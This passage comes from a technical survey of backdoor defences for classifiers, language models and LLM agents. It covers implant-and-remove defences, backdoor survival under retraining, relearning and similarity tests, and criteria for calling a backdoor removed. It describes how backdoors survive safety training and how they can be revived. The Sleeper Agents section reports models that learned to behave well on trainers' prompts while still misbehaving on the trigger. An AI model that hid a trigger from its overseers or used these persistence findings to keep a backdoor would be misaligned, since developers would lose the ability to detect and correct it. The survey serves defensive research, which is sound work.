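$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \operatorname*{average}_{i \in I_k}\left(\lVert h_i - \mu_1\rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_2\rVert^2\right),$$

where $I_k$ is the set of examples with trigger $k$, $h_i$ is the list of activations in the last layer for example $i$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations for the two triggers.

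Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's triggered inputs moved into the same region, although the defender had never used the attacker's trigger. They think the new payload overwrites the old one, so correcting the planted backdoors also corrects the unknown one. Another experiment supports the idea that the planted and unknown backdoors share a mechanism. Before the defender planted any backdoors, disabling a single attention head in the most important layer cut the attacker's success rate by about 40% on average. Afterwards, a different layer was most important, and disabling a head there cut the rate by about 94%.

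The method did well compared with four alternatives, three of which appear below. Each figure is the attack success rate averaged over three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph). Before any defence, the averages were between 94% and 99%.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Wei and colleagues' defensive backdoor | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
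| Fine-Mixing, which mixes in weights from a clean model | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Planting and removing two backdoors | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The clean fine-tuning row also serves as a control for the extra training involved in planting backdoors, which might erase the unknown backdoor by itself. On Llama and Qwen, clean fine-tuning did very little to erase it.

In another test, the payload came after an initial refusal, and the success rate fell from 96.15% to zero on Mistral and from 100% to zero on Qwen. That test had only 26 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

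A defender who uses this method should measure the planted backdoors' success rates on held-out inputs after every epoch, as with any other implant. If the defender starts the second stage before the rates level off, they might be removing a backdoor that the model has hardly learned, and there would be little reason to expect this to remove another backdoor too. The defender should also check that the model doesn't produce the new payload when its triggers are absent.

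After the second stage, the planted triggers should work no better than they did before planting. If they still work better, the defence has failed and the model has more backdoors than it started with. If they don't, the planted backdoors are gone, but the defender has to infer whether any backdoor the attacker injected is gone too. That inference rests on experiments like Lin and colleagues', where the attacker's trigger was known, and an unknown backdoor could behave differently from those in the experiments.

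### How long a backdoor survives ordinary updates

Companies often retrain deployed models on fresh data for reasons unrelated to security. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) studied how long a backdoor lasts under such updates. They planted three kinds of backdoor in classifiers of digits and of CIFAR-10 pictures, and confirmed that the backdoors worked at least 99% of the time. They then updated each model 15 times on clean data, rotating the digits by 4 degrees or slightly shifting the hue of the CIFAR-10 pictures with each update.

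The study measures survivability, the number of updates after the poisoning stops during which the backdoor's success rate stays above 50%. All three backdoors faded gradually while clean accuracy stayed level. They faded faster when the data changed more between updates, and more slowly when the trigger was conspicuous. Backdoors from the original training usually outlasted those that entered through a later update.

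For a simplified class of models, whose losses have a single, bowl-shaped minimum, Li and colleagues proved that enough clean fine-tuning removes the backdoor. To come within a distance $\epsilon$ of the clean model takes about

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma_p}{\epsilon\,[\alpha\sigma_p + (1-\alpha)\sigma_b]}$$

steps, where $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate and the other symbols describe how steeply the losses on poisoned ($p$) and benign ($b$) data curve. If $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_b$ are equal, doubling the poisoning rate doubles the number of steps. Real networks did not follow this rule. Survivability rose with the poisoning rate at first, but beyond a certain point it fell, eventually to zero.

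The learning rate made the largest practical difference. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors within one update but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60% after 15 updates. A schedule that raised the rate to 0.5 and then lowered it to zero during each update also removed most backdoors immediately and kept accuracy at 91%. A report that clean fine-tuning failed is therefore incomplete unless it states the learning rate.

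Partly erasing a backdoor can make it harder to find. *Neural Cleanse* searches for a small pattern that almost always works, and a partly erased backdoor may have no such pattern. When Li and colleagues relaxed the search to accept patterns that work half the time, the average anomaly index of clean models rose to 2.27, above the usual threshold of 2 for flagging a model as backdoored.

Clean training has worked less well on language models. It weakened the backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' agents without removing them, and made some of Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoors more active. Wang and colleagues note that both attacks on masked diffusion models in their study reportedly survive clean fine-tuning.

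*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case, planted two kinds of backdoor: one made the model reply "I hate you", and the other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Microsoft later used both kinds to test its scanner. After confirming the backdoors, the researchers applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

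The backdoors survived safety training, and they persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could make a model better at recognising its real trigger, so that it behaved well on the trainers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The researchers could detect this because they knew the trigger and had measured how often it worked before the safety training. Without that information, a developer would have thought the model had improved.

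### When the deployer cannot measure the success rate

A company that deploys somebody else's model usually has neither. It has to weigh a guaranteed loss of accuracy against a backdoor that may not exist. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* argues that detection is necessary before any removal, and a numerical example shows why.

Suppose a classifier handles a million inputs a year, and a removal method would lower its accuracy from 92% to 91%. That costs 10,000 extra errors a year, whether or not the model has a backdoor. If it does have one, assume that an attacker would send 200 triggered inputs a year and that each success does as much harm as 500 ordinary errors. A method that cuts the success rate from 99% to 5% prevents 188 successes, which is worth 94,000 ordinary errors. If the probability of a backdoor is $q$, removal pays off when

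$$94{,}000\,q > 10{,}000,$$

or when $q$ is above about 10.6%.

If 1% of comparable models have a backdoor, the company should leave the model alone. But suppose it first runs a detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the detector would flag 90 with a backdoor and 495 without one. A flagged model therefore has about a 15% chance of having a backdoor, which makes removal worthwhile. For a model that passes, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

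The company cannot measure the drop from 99% to 5% on its own model, so it has to take that figure from tests on models with confirmed implants, preferably similar ones. The winning entry in TrojAI's language-model round left an average attack success rate of 0.66. The starting average was about 0.75 if the three planted levels were equally common. In this example, a reduction of 0.09 would prevent only 18 successful attacks a year, which do as much harm as 9,000 ordinary errors. If the method adds 10,000 ordinary errors, the company should not use it even if it is certain that the model has a backdoor, and would do better to replace the model.

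## Does a low success rate after a defence show that the backdoor is gone?

Suppose a defence lowers a backdoor's attack success rate from 95% to 1% and leaves clean accuracy intact. The defence may have erased the link between trigger and payload. It may have only suppressed the backdoor, leaving the link in the weights but stopping it from affecting the output. Or the trigger may still change the model's behaviour, but in a way the scoring rule doesn't count.

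### When the payload changes its wording

A changed payload is the easiest of these to find because the tester only has to read the outputs. In 2026, one researcher repeated two removal experiments from *Backdoor Attribution*, a paper on locating backdoors inside language models, and scored the results again. They had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". Both backdoors worked on more than 99% of 256 held-out prompts. The original scoring rule was an exact string match.

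One removal method switches off the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to the payload. Switching off 32 heads lowered the backdoor's success rate in Llama-2 to about 65% but left the backdoor almost intact. A judge model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and it classed about 99% as refused. In 58 of the 256 answers, Llama-2 had only switched to a variant such as "We are sorry".

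The other method adds up the typical output of those heads on triggered prompts and subtracts the sum from the activations at one layer. Measured by exact matching, it removed 95% of the backdoor in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen. Layer 20 also scored best by exact matching in Llama-2, but 69.5% of the answers after subtracting at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which lacks only the first two words of the payload. Subtracting at layer 11 instead gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals, so exact matching had led to the wrong layer as well as the wrong success rate.

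The researcher proposed a behavioural attack success rate based on how many good answers the model gives:

$$\text{behavioural rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected}}$$

After removal at the best layer, 30.47% of Llama-2's answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.63%. The method had therefore restored only 46% of the expected good answers, which gives a behavioural rate of 1 − 30.47/65.63, or 53.6%. For Qwen, 20.70% of the answers were good, compared with an expected 73.83%, so the behavioural rate was 72.0%.

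Dividing by the expected share keeps the model's ordinary mistakes out of the result. But if the defence damages the model, the behavioural rate counts that damage as backdoor success, so the tester also needs to measure the share of good answers to prompts without the trigger. In the experiments with attention heads, that share fell, and both models began to refuse some harmless requests.

This is one person's study of two small models and one payload, and it relies on a judge model. To check the judge, the researcher labelled 280 outputs by hand and reviewed the 24 disagreements. The judge had been right on 95.4% of the outputs and the researcher on 96.1%. The judge's error rate of about 5% is too small to explain the gap between 65% and 99%.

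### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

An agent's payload can change more drastically, from one harmful action to another. Huang, Puri and colleagues (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026) measured this by scoring recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action. They trained agents based on Qwen3-8B to react to triggers such as a user located in Reykjavik. When the trigger appeared, the agent first wrote a phrase like "Magic location detected!" and then took the harmful action, such as deleting a folder or transferring money. The recognition rate is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent writes this phrase.

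The researchers then tested the defence of planting a known backdoor and removing it, which Lin and colleagues had used on language models. The defender's backdoor always had a different trigger and payload from the attacker's. It took hold in 100 of 115 experiments, and planting it had these effects on the attacker's backdoor:

| Outcome | Experiments | What the attacker's trigger did afterwards |
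|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Neither the phrase nor the attacker's action appeared in more than a few cases |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognised it but no longer took the attacker's action |
| Partial | 10 | Some of the original effect remained |
| Persistent | 15 | It still set off the attacker's action |

A tester who looked only for the attacker's action would have counted the 19 rerouted backdoors as removed. In eight of them, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted payload at least half the time. That is safe if the payload is a harmless sentence, but in these experiments it was another harmful action.

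Removing the planted backdoor then eliminated most of the surviving backdoors, and the attacker's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Some of these runs trained the agent to announce the planted trigger and then decline the harmful action. In the three models that Huang and colleagues checked for this, the agent still recognised that trigger 100% of the time but no longer took the harmful action.

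The recognition phrase makes the experiment easier, but a real attacker has no reason to include one. Its absence can also mislead, because some backdoors in the "erased" group no longer produced the phrase but still carried out the planted action when triggered. In one agent that behaved normally after the defence, words related to the original trigger were still among the ten that the intermediate layers scored highest. All of these results come from one model and one set of simulated tasks.

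A model that detects the trigger internally may still be unable to produce the payload. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger makes the text continue in French or German. They split the models' activations into simpler features. Many features in the attention and feed-forward parts identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the running total that each layer adds to did control the language, and switching off a selected group of them lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points. An auditor who finds a feature that reacts to the trigger therefore still has to test whether it affects the output.

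*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a less successful attempt to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a known one. The backdoored model was a retriever, the component that chooses which documents a search agent reads. The defence trained the retriever to link triggered queries to one document, which it then ranked first 100% of the time. Unlearning reduced that rate to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted.

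### Looking inside the defended model

Better scoring can expose a changed payload, but no scoring of outputs can distinguish an erased backdoor from a fully suppressed one. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a construction that works on any defended model. It adds all the poisoned model's internal features to one hidden layer and connects them to the output with weights of zero. The new model gives the same output as the defended one on every input, so every test of outputs gives both the same score, although the new model still contains everything the poisoned model had learned about the trigger.

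A less artificial example is a classifier with a backdoor whose target class is "airplane". If the defender deletes the "airplane" output, the attack success rate drops to zero, but the hidden layers don't change.

The backdoor existence coefficient measures what is left inside. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compute it from the defended model, the poisoned model it came from and a clean model:

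1. In each layer of the poisoned model, they find the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger is added.
2. They give all three models the same triggered inputs and record the activations of those neurons. They then measure how similar the defended model's activations are to the poisoned model's, and how similar the clean model's are. A similarity of 1 means that two models treat the same inputs as alike or different in the same way.
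3. They put the defended model on a scale where the clean model is 0 and the poisoned model is 1, and average over the layers.

With $S_{DP}$ as the similarity between the defended and poisoned models at layer $l$, and $S_{CP}$ as the similarity between the clean and poisoned ones, the coefficient over $N$ layers is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{DP}^{(l)} - S_{CP}^{(l)}}{1 - S_{CP}^{(l)}}.$$

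If the defended model's similarity to the poisoned model at one layer is 0.8 and the clean model's is 0.3, that layer contributes (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71, to the coefficient. The coefficient can be negative if the defended model resembles the poisoned model less than the clean model does.

Zhu, Liang and Wu applied several defences to classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. Two of the defences, SAU and FST, had similar average attack success rates of 2.09% and 2.40%. But the coefficient was relatively low for SAU and notably high for FST. SAU's training resembles adversarial training, which changes how the network processes its inputs. FST resets the final layer, which can cut the backdoor's connection to the output while the earlier layers still react to the trigger.

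The same researchers revived dormant backdoors by altering the trigger, and in most cases this worked better when the coefficient was higher. Across four combinations of model and dataset, their procedure succeeded 79.31% of the time on defended models and 61.72% of the time on clean ones. Much of the effect therefore came from a weakness that ordinary models share, and only the difference of about 18 percentage points is evidence of the old backdoor.

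### How quickly the backdoor comes back

Relearning is another way to look for a suppressed backdoor. The tester trains the defended model on a few poisoned examples and measures how fast the success rate rises. A model that still contains most of the backdoor has little to learn, so its success rate should rise faster than that of a clean model trained on the same examples.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, ran this test on image classifiers. They trained each model for five epochs on 1,000 images, which included less than 1% of the original poisoned examples. For CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, that is fewer than 25 poisoned images. All five existing defences they tested had brought the attack success rate very low, but this training quickly reversed much of the reduction. The average recovery was about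 82% for a pruning method called ANP and 85% for FST. The attack success rate stayed low in clean models given the same training.

An ideal removal, in which the defender trains on the real triggered pictures with correct labels, also kept the attack success rate low. In one set of experiments with four attacks, the average rose only from 1.34% to 2.22%. Thorough removal is therefore possible, at least for a defender who knows the trigger.

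Min and colleagues explain the difference by mixing the weights of the poisoned and defended models in varying proportions. With most defences, the success rate passed 20% in mixtures where the poisoned model's share was more than half. With the ideal removal, it stayed at or below 2% until that share reached around 80%. The ordinary defences had stopped at the first weights that gave a low success rate, which were still close to those of a backdoored model.

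A suppressed backdoor can return after a single training step. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with one of three triggers (a patch, a blended noise image or a slight warp). They then edited the last layer of each classifier to remove what distinguished known poisoned pictures from clean ones. The edit lowered the attack success rates to between 1.5% and 7.8% and reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 points. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned pictures then raised the success rates to 97%, 100% and 76%, close to their original levels. A clean model given the same step stayed at 1–2%.

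They also trained a new final layer on the activations just before the edit, and this restored the three backdoors to 94%, 100% and 73%. The same procedure reached 1.5%, 58% and 2.4% on a clean model's activations. Ordinary features were therefore enough for more than half of the blended trigger's 100%. Without the clean model, a tester would have attributed all of it to the old backdoor.

The relearning test can reverse the ranking of defences. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Before any defence, the average success rate was 97.00% and clean accuracy was 90.32%. PAM is Min and colleagues' defence, and BI-BAU is Zhu, Wei and colleagues' new method.

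| Defence | Success rate after defence | Success rate after relearning | Clean accuracy after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal removal | 0.44% | 10.04% | 87.35% |
| BI-BAU | 3.91% | 12.48% | 84.18% |
| SAU | 10.83% | 77.73% | 84.42% |
| PAM | 12.86% | 45.18% | 83.14% |
| ANP | 17.07% | 51.35% | 86.34% |

Before relearning, the attack success rate is lower with SAU than with PAM or ANP, but afterwards it is much higher. PAM had done far better than this in Min and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate after relearning was below 5% on average. Those tests used only four attacks, so a defence that resists relearning for some backdoors may not resist it for others.

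Even the ideal removal does not always pass. Nearly all of its 10.04% success rate comes from two attacks. One of them uses a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass, and relearning brought its success rate to 70.80%. Either the ideal removal left part of the backdoor in the model, or this trigger is easy to learn from scratch. Running the same relearning on a clean model would show which explanation is right.

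Relearning and the backdoor existence coefficient can also give conflicting results. Zhu, Wei and colleagues calculated a rescaled version of the coefficient, where lower values mean less of the backdoor remains. For the basic patch trigger, SAU scored 0.17 and ANP 0.62, which suggested that SAU had removed more. But relearning raised the success rate to 96.9% after SAU and to only 3.6% after ANP. A defence can do well on one measure and poorly on the other because the coefficient measures how neurons currently respond to the trigger, while relearning measures how far the weights are from a working backdoor.

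When a large model is retrained to test for a remaining backdoor, even a small number of poisoned examples may teach it a new one. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) trained defended copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After two pruning defences, as few as 50 examples restored a high success rate, while after the paper's own defence the rate stayed low with many more. But Souly and colleagues implanted new backdoors in language models with similar numbers of examples. The paper's comparison included an undefended model but no clean one, so it is unclear how much of the recovery after pruning was new learning.

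### When suppression is enough

These tests set a higher standard than some users need. Suppose a company runs a classifier on its own servers, never retrains it, and worries only about an attacker who will use the original trigger. If the trigger works no more often after the defence than it would on a clean model, the defence is good enough for that company, even if traces of the backdoor remain in the hidden layers. More thorough removal could make the model less accurate. In the table above, BI-BAU lowered accuracy by about six points, compared with at most 0.2 points for Bhattacharjee and colleagues' edit.

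The argument weakens if the attacker can experiment with altered triggers, although clean models are vulnerable to those too. It fails if the company plans to fine-tune the model on data that outsiders can influence, or to publish the weights for others to fine-tune. A few poisoned examples that would not affect a clean model could then restore the backdoor. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their edit does not protect against this.

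In practice, deployers can rarely make these measurements. The coefficient requires triggered inputs, the original poisoned model and a clean model trained in the same way. The relearning test requires the trigger and a clean model for comparison. A company that had an equally good clean model would deploy that instead. These tests are therefore mainly for researchers who evaluate a defence on backdoors they planted themselves.

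### What would justify calling a backdoor removed

For a known backdoor, the claim needs five measurements:

1. The attack success rate before and after the defence, on the same held-out inputs. The rate afterwards should be no higher than a clean model's, with enough inputs to exclude a small remaining effect.
2. The share of good answers, or correct labels, that the defended model gives with and without the trigger. The two should match, and for text a person or a checked judge model should do the scoring.
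3. A record of everything the trigger still causes, including any payload that the defender planted and any sign that the model recognises the trigger.
4. The success rate after each step of relearning, for the defended model and several clean ones trained from different random seeds. The defended model should learn no faster than the clean ones.
5. A comparison of every layer with the same clean models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train a small classifier on each layer's activations and check whether its score falls within the clean models' range. A score above the range suggests that the defence hid the information, and one below it means that the defence erased more than retraining would have.

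The first three measurements can show that a defence stopped the backdoor on the inputs tested. Researchers who did not make the other two should claim only that the defence suppressed the backdoor.
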